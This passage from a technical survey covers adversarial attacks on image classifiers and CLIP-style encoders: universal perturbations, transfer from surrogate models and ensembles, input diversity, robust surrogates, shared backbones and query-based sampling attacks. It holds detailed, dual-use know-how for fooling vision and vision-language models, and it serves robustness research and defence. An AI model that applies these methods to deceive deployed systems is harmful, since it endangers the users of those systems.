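Park and colleagues object more directly. They gave training images random labels from ten classes, added to each image a perturbation that targeted its new label, and trained a fresh network on the result. Only the perturbations linked these images to their labels. On unperturbed, correctly labelled images, the network trained with ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, and the one trained with universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Guessing would give 10%. Universal perturbations therefore carry much less of the information that separates real classes.

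Accuracy fell to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work for only two images, and to 21.8% when it had to work for 32. Part of this drop may have a simpler cause, since a network trained repeatedly on the same few patterns can learn those patterns and ignore everything else. Either way, a feature can dominate one network's scores without being very useful for classification, so the result limits what "strong feature" can mean but doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues.

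Universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than perturbations made for a single input. Park and colleagues took random patches from universal perturbations and found that the patches most recognisable as the target class were also the most effective at fooling the model.

### Whether the errors collapse into a few classes

If either the class-direction account or the feature account is right, a universal perturbation should send many different images to the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this for GoogLeNet by drawing an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. The attack was untargeted, so the researchers had not specified these dominant labels in advance.

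Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues graphed the effect of a universal perturbation on GoogLeNet, drawing an arrow from each class to the label its perturbed images most often receive. The graph has several dominant labels, whereas Park and colleagues describe untargeted universal perturbations as generally pushing most images towards one common class. Because each arrow shows only the most common outcome for a class, the graph doesn't show what share of all images ends up in the top few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Jetley and colleagues' results offer another explanation, that the perturbation contains a direction the network associates with the dominant class.

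### What is lost when one perturbation must serve every input

At equal $\varepsilon$, an attacker who can choose the best perturbation for each image succeeds at least as often as one who must use the same perturbation for every image, because the universal perturbation is also allowed for each image. Using a universal perturbation therefore lowers the best possible success rate by at most the difference between the universal rate and 100%, and this bound holds even if the adapted rate hasn't been measured. The table uses untargeted rates for a budget of 10 steps.

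| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 88.9% | 11.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 94.3% | 5.7 points |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 90.1% | 9.9 points |

The last column is 100% minus Zhang and colleagues' rate. They optimised the perturbation by gradient descent on batches of images, and much of the shortfall in the original results evidently came from a weaker algorithm rather than from using one perturbation for many images. They describe their rate as the share of misclassified images, not of changed labels, which may account for a small part of the difference from the original results. Targeted attacks can fall further short of 100%. With "sea lion" as the target, their rate was about 83% on VGG-16 but only 58% on GoogLeNet.

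An attacker gives up much more by using one perturbation for every image when the budget is small. If random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network, dividing by $\sqrt d$ puts the distance to the boundary at about 50 for a typical ImageNet picture. The universal perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images had a length of 2,000, about 40 times that distance. An attacker limited to a length of 100 could still fool the network on most images with a separate perturbation for each, but would have to shrink the universal perturbation to a twentieth of its size. So a universal perturbation works nearly as well as image-specific ones at the large budgets that researchers usually choose.

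### One perturbation for many image encoders

Researchers are still studying universal perturbations and now apply them well beyond ImageNet classifiers. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find them. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies them to decoders that recover a message from a noisy transmission. One of its two attacks computes a shared direction from a matrix of second moments over many samples, much like the earlier search for a common subspace. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on vision-language driving systems.

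The broadest results come from X-Transfer, the method with which Huang and colleagues attacked CLIP encoders. A CLIP encoder turns images and texts into vectors, and it can classify a picture by finding the class name whose vector is closest. X-Transfer looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves each picture's vector away from its original position, averaged over images and over $k$ surrogate encoders $f_i$:

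$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_x\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{sim}\bigl(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\bigr).$$

The surrogates come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders. Using the whole pool at every step would take a lot of compute, so the algorithm picks a quarter of it each time. It ranks encoder $i$ by $R_i+\sqrt{2\ln n/n_i}$, where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains, $n_i$ is the number of times it has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. It therefore favours encoders that it has rarely tried or that the perturbation doesn't yet fool. The budget is 12 steps.

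Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pool and on four vision-language models. They define success rate as the relative drop in a model's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a 75% success rate. These rates aren't comparable with the fooling rates above.

| Test | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, mean of eight datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
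| Classification, ImageNet | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Captions by BLIP-2, COCO photographs | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Answers by MiniGPT-4, VizWiz photographs | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

The "super transferability" is very uneven. On questions about VizWiz photographs, the largest pool did slightly worse than the middle-sized one for all four vision-language models.

The method's success seems to depend more on the size and variety of the encoder pool than on the rule that favours encoders which are hard to fool, though Huang and colleagues mainly credit the rule. In their results, a single surrogate gave 48.4%, choosing at random from 16 encoders gave 66.9%, and choosing by the rule gave 69.2%, so most of the gain came from having more encoders. The choice of images mattered less here too, since replacing ImageNet with COCO photographs lowered the mean only from 69.2%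 to 65.4%.

X-Transfer also produced targeted perturbations that often worked on unseen encoders. Huang and colleagues optimised perturbations towards ten text descriptions, added each description to the list of class names, and counted how often an encoder matched a perturbed image to it. With 64 surrogates, the mean success rate on the nine unseen encoders was 80.4%. Zhang and colleagues had made each of their perturbations on one ImageNet classifier, and these almost never made an unrelated network predict the target class. The difference may arise because CLIP encoders have more in common with each other, but a pattern can evidently act as the same feature for many of them if the attacker optimises it on enough surrogates.

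The untargeted patterns often look like buildings mixed with scraps of text. CLIP encoders match them to unrelated concepts, such as cheese, so the concept a model matches to a pattern needn't be the one a person sees in it.

### Models trained to resist

Training a network on images with universal perturbations protects it only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images that contained perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation's fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%. They later attributed this to the many different universal perturbations in the curved subspace, since a network that has learned to resist some remains vulnerable to others.

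Adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps making new perturbations of the training images to fool the current model, protects much better against perturbations of the kind used in training. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned this way with a budget of 2 steps. The 12-step universal perturbation lowered the encoders' classification scores by only 13.4% and 6.6% on average. These drops are not exactly comparable with those of ordinary encoders, because each is relative to the encoder's own starting score and adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

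The protection was also narrow. Huang and colleagues tested universal perturbations with a limit on their Euclidean length but no separate limit on each pixel, and these lowered the scores by 58.3% and 27.0%. A universal patch, which replaces part of the image, lowered the scores by 96.2% and 95.8%, about as much as it did on ordinary encoders.

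## Why a perturbation made on one model can fool another

Huang and colleagues' perturbations worked on CLIP encoders outside the surrogate pool, while Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbations almost never made an unrelated network classify images as sea lions. An explanation of model-level transfer has to account for both results. Most attacks on surrogates follow the gradient, so it is a good place to start.

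### The first-order case

Let $J_t$ be the target's loss and $g_t$ its gradient at the benign input $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$J_t(x+\delta)-J_t(x)\approx g_t\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_t$ and uses the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ instead. If the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best first-order step on the surrogate is $\delta=\varepsilon g_s/\|g_s\|$. The target's loss then rises by about

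$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_t\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target could raise its loss by $\varepsilon\|g_t\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of that rise that survives the change of model.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the target gradient is (3, 4) and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The fast gradient sign method uses the sign step, which limits the change to each pixel value separately.

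| Gradient the attacker follows | $\cos\theta$ | Euclidean step | Rise in target's loss | Sign step | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.48 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | (−0.08, 0.06) | 0 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | (−0.08, −0.06) | −0.48 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.7 |

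A Euclidean step along the surrogate gradient (−4, 3) does not raise the target's loss, but a sign step still raises it a little because the gradient has the right sign for the pixel value that matters more to the target.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same linear approximation to derive an upper bound on the success of a transfer attack. It identifies three factors: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies with its training data. The researchers tested these factors on classifiers from logistic regression to neural networks, using handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Targets with large gradients were easier to fool, and attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were aligned with the target's. Simple surrogates usually did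 better than complex ones because their loss surfaces varied less.

An attacker with a large budget needs very little alignment between models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different image classifiers are almost orthogonal, which seems to contradict the alignment account. But if the decision boundary is flat, a step whose direction has cosine $c$ with $g_t$ only has to be $1/c$ times as long as the shortest step across. The universal perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images was about 40 times that shortest length, so a cosine of 0.025 would be enough. That is an angle of 88.6 degrees, but the cosine is still nearly ten times what a random direction typically has with 150,528 pixel values.

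A single gradient step leads toward whichever class is nearest in that direction, so it seldom achieves targeted transfer to any other class. When *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* followed one gradient direction away from an image, for example, the first wrong label that three ResNets gave was "orange".

Some evidence also comes from changing the alignment. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) describes networks trained to mix the internal representations of different classes. Attack gradients from two ordinary networks formed common clusters in a two-dimensional plot, but those from two networks trained this way did not. Perturbations that transferred between the networks trained this way were also harder to find. These results support the alignment account, but the training may also have affected transfer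 in other ways.

### Shared subspaces and nearby boundaries

If a perturbation needn't follow the gradient exactly, many different perturbations can work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular ones there are. Suppose that the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the model errs. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ must have a cosine of at least $\alpha=\gamma/(\varepsilon\|g\|)$ with the gradient $g$. The largest number of perpendicular vectors that can all meet this condition is

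$$k=\min\bigl(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor,\,d\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The vectors spread around the gradient like the ribs of an umbrella. Doubling the budget halves $\alpha$ and allows about four times as many.

They built such sets of vectors on one network, tried them on another, and then drew random perturbations from the space the vectors span. Both pairs of networks classified handwritten digits.

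| Networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random draws that fool the surrogate | Random draws that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The two fully connected networks shared about 25 directions on average, so their adversarial regions overlap in a sizeable subspace. The convolutional networks, which are closer to those used for photographs, shared only about two. The perturbations allowed for the fully connected pair were also large. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes each pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

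Tramèr and colleagues attribute the overlap to decision boundaries that lie close together. They compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network by moving away from each digit in a straight line and recording where each model's label changed. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the digit was to either. Measuring this distance along a line towards an adversarial example comes close to measuring transfer itself, so the more informative result is that the boundaries were also close along random lines and lines towards digits of another class.

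The distances also explain why a perturbation should go past the boundary of the model it was made on. For one neural network, the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. A perturbation that barely fools the first network may therefore fail on the second, while one of length 2 will usually fool both. Demontis and colleagues likewise prefer perturbations that make the surrogate err with high confidence over the smallest ones that make it err.

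Neither result makes transfer inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues considered the hypothesis that perturbations transfer between any two models that are accurate and individually vulnerable. They proved a version of it for some simple models, with the attacker shifting an input along the difference between the two classes' average images. But they also altered the digit dataset so that perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though both were vulnerable.

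### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

Two boundaries can lie close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. For example, one boundary might zigzag along a straight line, rising and falling at 45 degrees, while a second falls wherever the first rises and rises wherever it falls. The two are at right angles except at the corners. But if the zigzags are tiny, any step that clearly crosses the line crosses both boundaries. *TRS* (2021), which introduces a way of training ensembles to resist transfer, uses this kind of case to show that perpendicular gradients alone can't prevent transfer.

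The zigzag is possible because the gradient changes abruptly. Suppose instead that the target's loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. The error in the first-order estimate then has a limit:

$$\bigl|J_t(x+\delta)-J_t(x)-g_t\cdot\delta\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2 .$$

In the two-pixel example with $\beta=10$, the error in the estimated rise in loss is at most 0.05. The perturbation made on the surrogate with gradient (4, 3) is therefore certain to raise the target's loss by at least 0.43, while the one made on the surrogate with gradient (−4, 3) can raise it by at most 0.05. With $\beta=200$, the error can be as large as 1, which is more than any of the estimated rises, so the gradients at $x$ can't establish whether either perturbation will raise the target's loss.

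*TRS* proves upper and lower bounds on transferability that depend on gradient similarity and smoothness. Its training method therefore makes the members of an ensemble smooth and their gradients dissimilar. This is compatible with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer better from surrogates with smoother losses. When the models are smooth, transfer depends largely on the angle between their gradients, so a smooth surrogate is of little use to an attacker unless its gradient is aligned with the target's.

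### Predictive features that people do not use

The geometric accounts don't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients or boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data. They argue that standard datasets contain many "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that people can't interpret and a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy favors classifiers that use these features. If two classifiers learn the same pattern, an attacker who reverses it will mislead both.

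Park and colleagues' test with random labels supports the idea that these patterns are predictive. Their network could learn only from the perturbations and still classified most unaltered images correctly, so ordinary perturbations must contain information about the real classes that a second network can learn. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Ilyas and colleagues' experiments showed that non-robust features can account for much of networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet.

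*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* disputes the implied division between robust and non-robust features. It argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and it uses this connection to make targeted perturbations that transfer well. If so, non-robust features may be easier for people to interpret than noisy-looking perturbations suggest.

The feature account is compatible with the gradient account. If both models raise the score for "frog" in response to the same pattern, both gradients will have a component along it, and $\cos\theta$ will reflect how much the two models share. But knowing that models share features isn't enough to predict how well a perturbation will transfer between a given pair, so attackers and defenders still have to measure it.

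### Overfitting to the surrogate

A surrogate's gradient also contains a part that no other model shares. An attack that takes many steps can exploit this part more fully, which explains why a ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 more often than a one-step attack but transferred worse to the seven other classifiers. Demontis and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a complex surrogate's loss is so irregular that the attack stops at a peak found only in that surrogate. The perturbation may then fail even on the same type of model trained on different data.

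One remedy is momentum, in which the attacker steps in the direction of a running sum of gradients rather than the latest one:

$$m_{k+1}=\mu m_k+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=\Pi\bigl(x_k+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(m_{k+1})\bigr).$$

Suppose that every gradient contains the same useful component plus a random one that is independent at each step. With $\mu=1$, ten steps multiply the useful part of the sum by 10 and the random part by only about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Momentum can't cancel a component specific to the surrogate if it points the same way at every step.

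Using several surrogates can remove some of those persistent peculiarities. Suppose that the gradients of any two models, including the target, have cosine $c$. Scaling the gradients of $K$ surrogates to equal length and averaging them gives a direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is

$$\frac{c\sqrt K}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)c}} .$$

With $c=0.05$, one surrogate gives 0.05, four give 0.09, sixteen give 0.15 and sixty-four give 0.20, approaching a limit of $\sqrt c\approx0.22$. The gains therefore shrink as the ensemble grows, as they did when Huang and colleagues enlarged their pool from 16 encoders to 64. The formula also assumes that the target resembles the surrogates as much as they resemble each other. Adding surrogates of the same kind won't help much against a different kind of target.

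Input transformations offer a similar benefit using only one surrogate. In the input diversity method, the attacker randomly shrinks the current image and pads it back to full size before computing each gradient. The parts of the gradient that depend on the exact position and scale of the pixels vary from step to step and tend to cancel. The attack becomes slightly less effective on the surrogate but usually more effective on other models.

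### When resizing helps and when it hurts

Many attacks now apply input diversity by default, but Jiang and Chen (2026) show in *The Scissors Effect* that it can make transfer worse. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers with perturbations crafted on two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Each attack took ten steps with momentum and had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

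| Surrogate | Success without input diversity | Success with input diversity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 58.6% | +14.6 points |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% | −10.3 points |

The direction was the same for all four targets. Jiang and Chen also tested resizing and shifting the image separately. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. On standard surrogates, both raised success, shifting more than resizing.

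They explain this as a trade-off between noise and distortion. A standard network's gradient changes direction a lot when the input changes by as little as one step on the 255-step scale, so averaging over transformed images removes noise. An adversarially trained network's gradient is already stable, so resizing only distorts it. Measurements on fifteen surrogates mostly fit this explanation. Input diversity displaced the gradient by similar amounts in both groups, but it reduced the variance for all six standard networks and increased it for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. The ninth does not fit, because its gradient was as noisy as a standard network's and averaging reduced the variance, yet input diversity still lowered its success rate by 6.6 points.

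The size of the effect depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker transformed half of the inputs, standard surrogates gained 2.1 to 3.9 points and two adversarially trained ones lost about 4. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the changes were at most 1.5 points in either direction and did not follow this pattern. The CIFAR-100 targets were also all robust, and Jiang and Chen acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of small images from that of robust targets. For large images, anyone who tests a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate should also run the attack without resizing, or the defence may look stronger than it is.

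### What robust training changes

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a better surrogate than the standard one even with input diversity. Whether adversarial training helps, and by how much, depends on its strength. Jiang and Chen compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training, using each to attack a Swin-B, a transformer-based classifier trained in the standard way.

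| Training budget (255-step scale) | Success without input diversity | Success with input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Without input diversity, a tiny training budget more than doubled the success rate, but a large one brought it back almost to its original level. With input diversity, the surrogate trained with the largest budget had a success rate well below that of the standard surrogate. Jiang and Chen cite earlier researchers who attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects. Robust training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but strong robust training also makes its gradients less similar to those of other models.

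Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) examined more architectures in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 models with a budget of 2 steps, then measured transfer from eight small surrogates to sixteen larger targets. Half of the models in each group had standard training. The attack had a budget of 16 steps and combined momentum with gradients averaged over twenty brightness levels of the image. The table gives average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, and its last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the original.

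| Surrogates | Targets | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of target, but only modestly so against standard ones. In 5 of the 32 pairings with standard targets, the standard version of the surrogate lowered accuracy more. Four of those five were between related architectures, possibly because perturbations that exploit a surrogate's peculiarities also work on a similar target. DenseNet201's accuracy, for example, fell to 8.5% under perturbations from the standard DenseNet121 and to 12.0% under those from the adversarially trained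 one.

Awad and colleagues believe that robust training makes models rely on object parts that other models also use. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responded to feather texture and patches of background. Their explanation is plausible, but a few pictures of what a network responds to are weak evidence for what caused a difference across 128 pairs of models.

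*RobustBlack* found the opposite for standard targets. Its robust surrogates lowered success against an undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points. They raised it by about 6.4 points against robust targets, where Awad and colleagues also found an increase. Training strength probably explains part of the disagreement over standard targets, because *RobustBlack* deliberately chose strongly defended surrogates and Awad and colleagues trained theirs lightly. It may not explain all of it. The most strongly trained ResNet-50 in the table above did worse than the standard one only with input diversity, but the robust surrogates in *RobustBlack* did worse against the undefended target with every attack. The attack budgets also differed, at 4 steps in *RobustBlack* and 16 in the other two studies. None of the three studies varied training strength and attack budget together, so an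 attacker can't assume that a robust surrogate is the better choice.

Standard surrogates fail almost completely against robust targets when the budget is small. With 4 steps, nine transfer attacks in *RobustBlack* fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.9% of images. AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks with full access to the target, fooled the same model on 43.8%. Perturbations within the budget therefore existed for many images, but attacks using standard surrogates rarely found them. One of the nine attacks, LGV, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about 90% of images.

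The first-order formula suggests two reasons for this failure. Robust training tends to shrink the target's gradient, which limits the rise in its loss whichever surrogate the attacker uses. It also changes the gradient's direction. *RobustBlack* compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different. The mismatch between a robust target and a standard surrogate is a form of the surrogate bias that can mislead query-based attacks.

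### Models that share a backbone

Many developers build a classifier from a public "backbone", a network that someone else has already trained to turn images into lists of features. They add a small classifying part, the head, and either train only the head or retrain everything. If two developers use the same backbone $B$ and leave it unchanged, the gradients of their models are

$$g_s=D^{\top}v_s,\qquad g_t=D^{\top}v_t,$$

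where $D$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the gradients of each head's loss with respect to the features. Only $v_s$ and $v_t$ can differ. A ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features, so both gradients lie in the same subspace of at most 2,048 dimensions, out of 150,528. Retraining the whole model changes $D$ and weakens this link.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested the effect on 352 models built from 21 pretrained backbones. They attacked each model with perturbations made on others that shared its backbone, about 20,000 pairs in all. Transferred perturbations worked nearly as well as white-box ones when the target's developer had trained only the head, but transfer was much weaker when the developer had retrained the whole network. The attacker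 benefited most from knowing which of these two methods the developer had used, then from knowing the dataset, and least from knowing the number of layers in the head.

The attacker doesn't need a head at all. Arakelyan and colleagues also used PGD to maximise

$$1-\cos\bigl(B(x),\,B(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

which moves the image's features away from their original direction without using any class labels. These perturbations transferred well even to fully retrained models and did better than almost all of the attacks from surrogates with heads. A surrogate's head may add peculiarities of its own, so that leaving it out reduces overfitting, although the experiments don't test this directly.

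Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beats a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only ten queries per image, a thousandth of the number Feng and colleagues used. A more useful comparison is with an attacker whose surrogate has the same backbone, dataset and training method as the target and differs only in training batch size. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well. A developer who builds on a public backbone therefore gains little protection from keeping the other training details secret.

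## The distribution of successful perturbations around an input

If a perturbation made on a surrogate fails to fool the target, submitting it again usually gets the same result. An attacker who has a probability distribution over perturbations can draw a different one, or use the target's scores on the failed draws to shift the distribution towards lower losses.

How much redrawing helps depends on whether the draws fail on the same images. If each draw has an independent 40% chance of fooling the target on every image, three draws fool it on about 78% of images. If every draw works on the same 40% of images, three draws do no better than one, and only shifting the distribution they are drawn from can help with the rest.

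Averaging over a distribution also smooths the loss, which *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives as its main reason for using one. Suppose the loss is 1 while the change to some pixel value is below 0.03, and 0 above that. The gradient is zero on both sides of the step, so the attacker can't use it to choose a direction. If the attacker instead draws the change from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.01, the average loss is 0.999 at $\mu=0$, 0.84 at $\mu=0.02$ and 0.5 at $\mu=0.03$. The attacker can then lower the average loss by following its gradient with respect to $\mu$.

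### The energy definition

Feng and colleagues describe the successes around a benign input $x$ with a conditional adversarial distribution, which is a probability distribution over perturbations given $x$. They take its form from energy-based models, in which low energy means high probability, and use the margin loss $L$ as the energy:

$$P(\delta\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda L(\delta,x)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\int_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}e^{-\lambda L(\delta,x)}\,d\delta .$$

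Perturbations outside the budget have zero density. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the total probability one, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the density falls as the loss rises. If only four perturbations were possible and $\lambda=1$, the probabilities would be as follows.

| Perturbation | Loss | $e^{-\text{loss}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
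| C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| D | 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The margin loss is zero for every successful perturbation, so one that barely fools the model is as likely as one that fools it by a wide margin.

With real images, $\lambda$ has to be much larger because failures vastly outnumber successes. Suppose one perturbation in a million within the budget fools the model and all the others have a loss of 1.5. With $\lambda=1$, a draw from the energy distribution succeeds only about 4.5 times in a million. With $\lambda=20$, it succeeds almost every time. Feng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100 on held-out images and chose 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.

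The loss they use in training no longer treats all successes equally. It adds a slack $\xi=20$ to the margin before cutting it off at zero, so the loss reaches zero only when the best wrong class leads by 20. A perturbation with a lead of 0.3 has a loss of 19.7, and one with a lead of 5 has a loss of 15. With $\lambda=1$, the second would have about 110 times the density of the first, and with $\lambda=20$ the ratio exceeds $10^{40}$. The training loss therefore strongly favours perturbations that go well past the surrogate's decision boundary, which are also more likely to transfer.

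### Ways to represent the distribution

The energy formula gives the relative density of any perturbation, but not a way to draw one. For that, the attacker needs a distribution that is easy to sample.

NATTACK draws $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, converts it into an image with values between 0 and 1 using $\tfrac12(\tanh z+1)$, and clips the difference from the benign input to the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues choose $\sigma$ by trying several values and fit $\mu$ to each input by querying the target. For ImageNet, they give $z$ only 3,072 entries, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and enlarge it by interpolation. They also train a network on earlier successful attacks to propose a starting $\mu$ for a new image. Their default settings allow 600 rounds of 300 draws, or 180,000 queries per image, eighteen times the limit that Feng and colleagues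 set.

NATTACK is similar to the NES attack, which also averages the loss over Gaussian draws. NES uses the average to estimate a gradient, takes a step and then projects the result back into the perturbation budget. NATTACK projects each draw before querying the target, so it averages the loss over perturbations the attacker could submit.

NATTACK fits a separate mean for every image, so Feng and colleagues' objection that a Gaussian ignores how perturbations depend on the benign input is unfair to it. Their better objection is that a Gaussian may be too simple. Because NATTACK uses one $\sigma$ for all entries, its Gaussian is spherical before the conversion and clipping, whereas the successful perturbations around an image may form a long or bent region.

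TREMBA also samples from a Gaussian, but in a low-dimensional space. A generator trained on a surrogate model turns each sample into a perturbation. The generator is the same for all inputs, and only the point in that space differs from input to input.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic data. They train it on unaltered images only and never change it afterwards. To attack an image, AdvFlow runs the flow backwards to find the noise vector that would have produced it, and then searches near that vector:

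$$z_{\text{adv}}=z_{\text{clean}}+\mu+\sigma\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Running the flow forwards again gives a slightly different image, which AdvFlow clips to the budget. Only $z_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu$ depend on the input. The perturbations tend to follow the shapes in the picture, which makes them harder for detectors to notice. AdvFlow also needs no surrogate classifier, so one flow can serve against any target trained on the same kind of images.

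Feng and colleagues' CG-Attack uses a conditional flow trained on surrogates, so the mapping from noise to perturbation changes with the benign input. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed DTA for targets that return only labels. It also uses a conditional flow, but never adjusts the flow based on those labels.

| Method | Shared by all inputs | Depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | $\sigma$, the network that proposes a starting mean | $\mu$ |
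| TREMBA | The generator | The point in the low-dimensional space |
| AdvFlow | The flow, $\sigma$ | $z_{\text{clean}}$, $\mu$ |
| CG-Attack | The flow's weights, the starting Gaussian | The mapping those weights produce, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once queries begin |
| DTA | The flow's weights, $\mu$, $\sigma$ | The mapping only |

Feng and colleagues compared the four methods that use scores in untargeted attacks on a ResNet for each dataset.

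| Method | CIFAR-10 success | Mean queries | Median | ImageNet success | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | 99.6% | 767 | 628 | 95.3% | 1,125 | 760 |
| TREMBA | 90.9% | 121 | 64 | 100% | 332 | 121 |
| AdvFlow | 97.2% | 841 | 598 | 96.7% | 746 | 482 |
| CG-Attack | 100% | 82 | 1 | 97.3% | 210 | 21 |

A flexible distribution doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the number of queries. AdvFlow's flow can represent more complicated shapes than NATTACK's Gaussian, yet the two attacks needed about the same number of queries on CIFAR-10. TREMBA, which also uses a Gaussian, needed far fewer. TREMBA and CG-Attack both learned from surrogates which perturbations fool a classifier, whereas AdvFlow's flow learned only what images look like.

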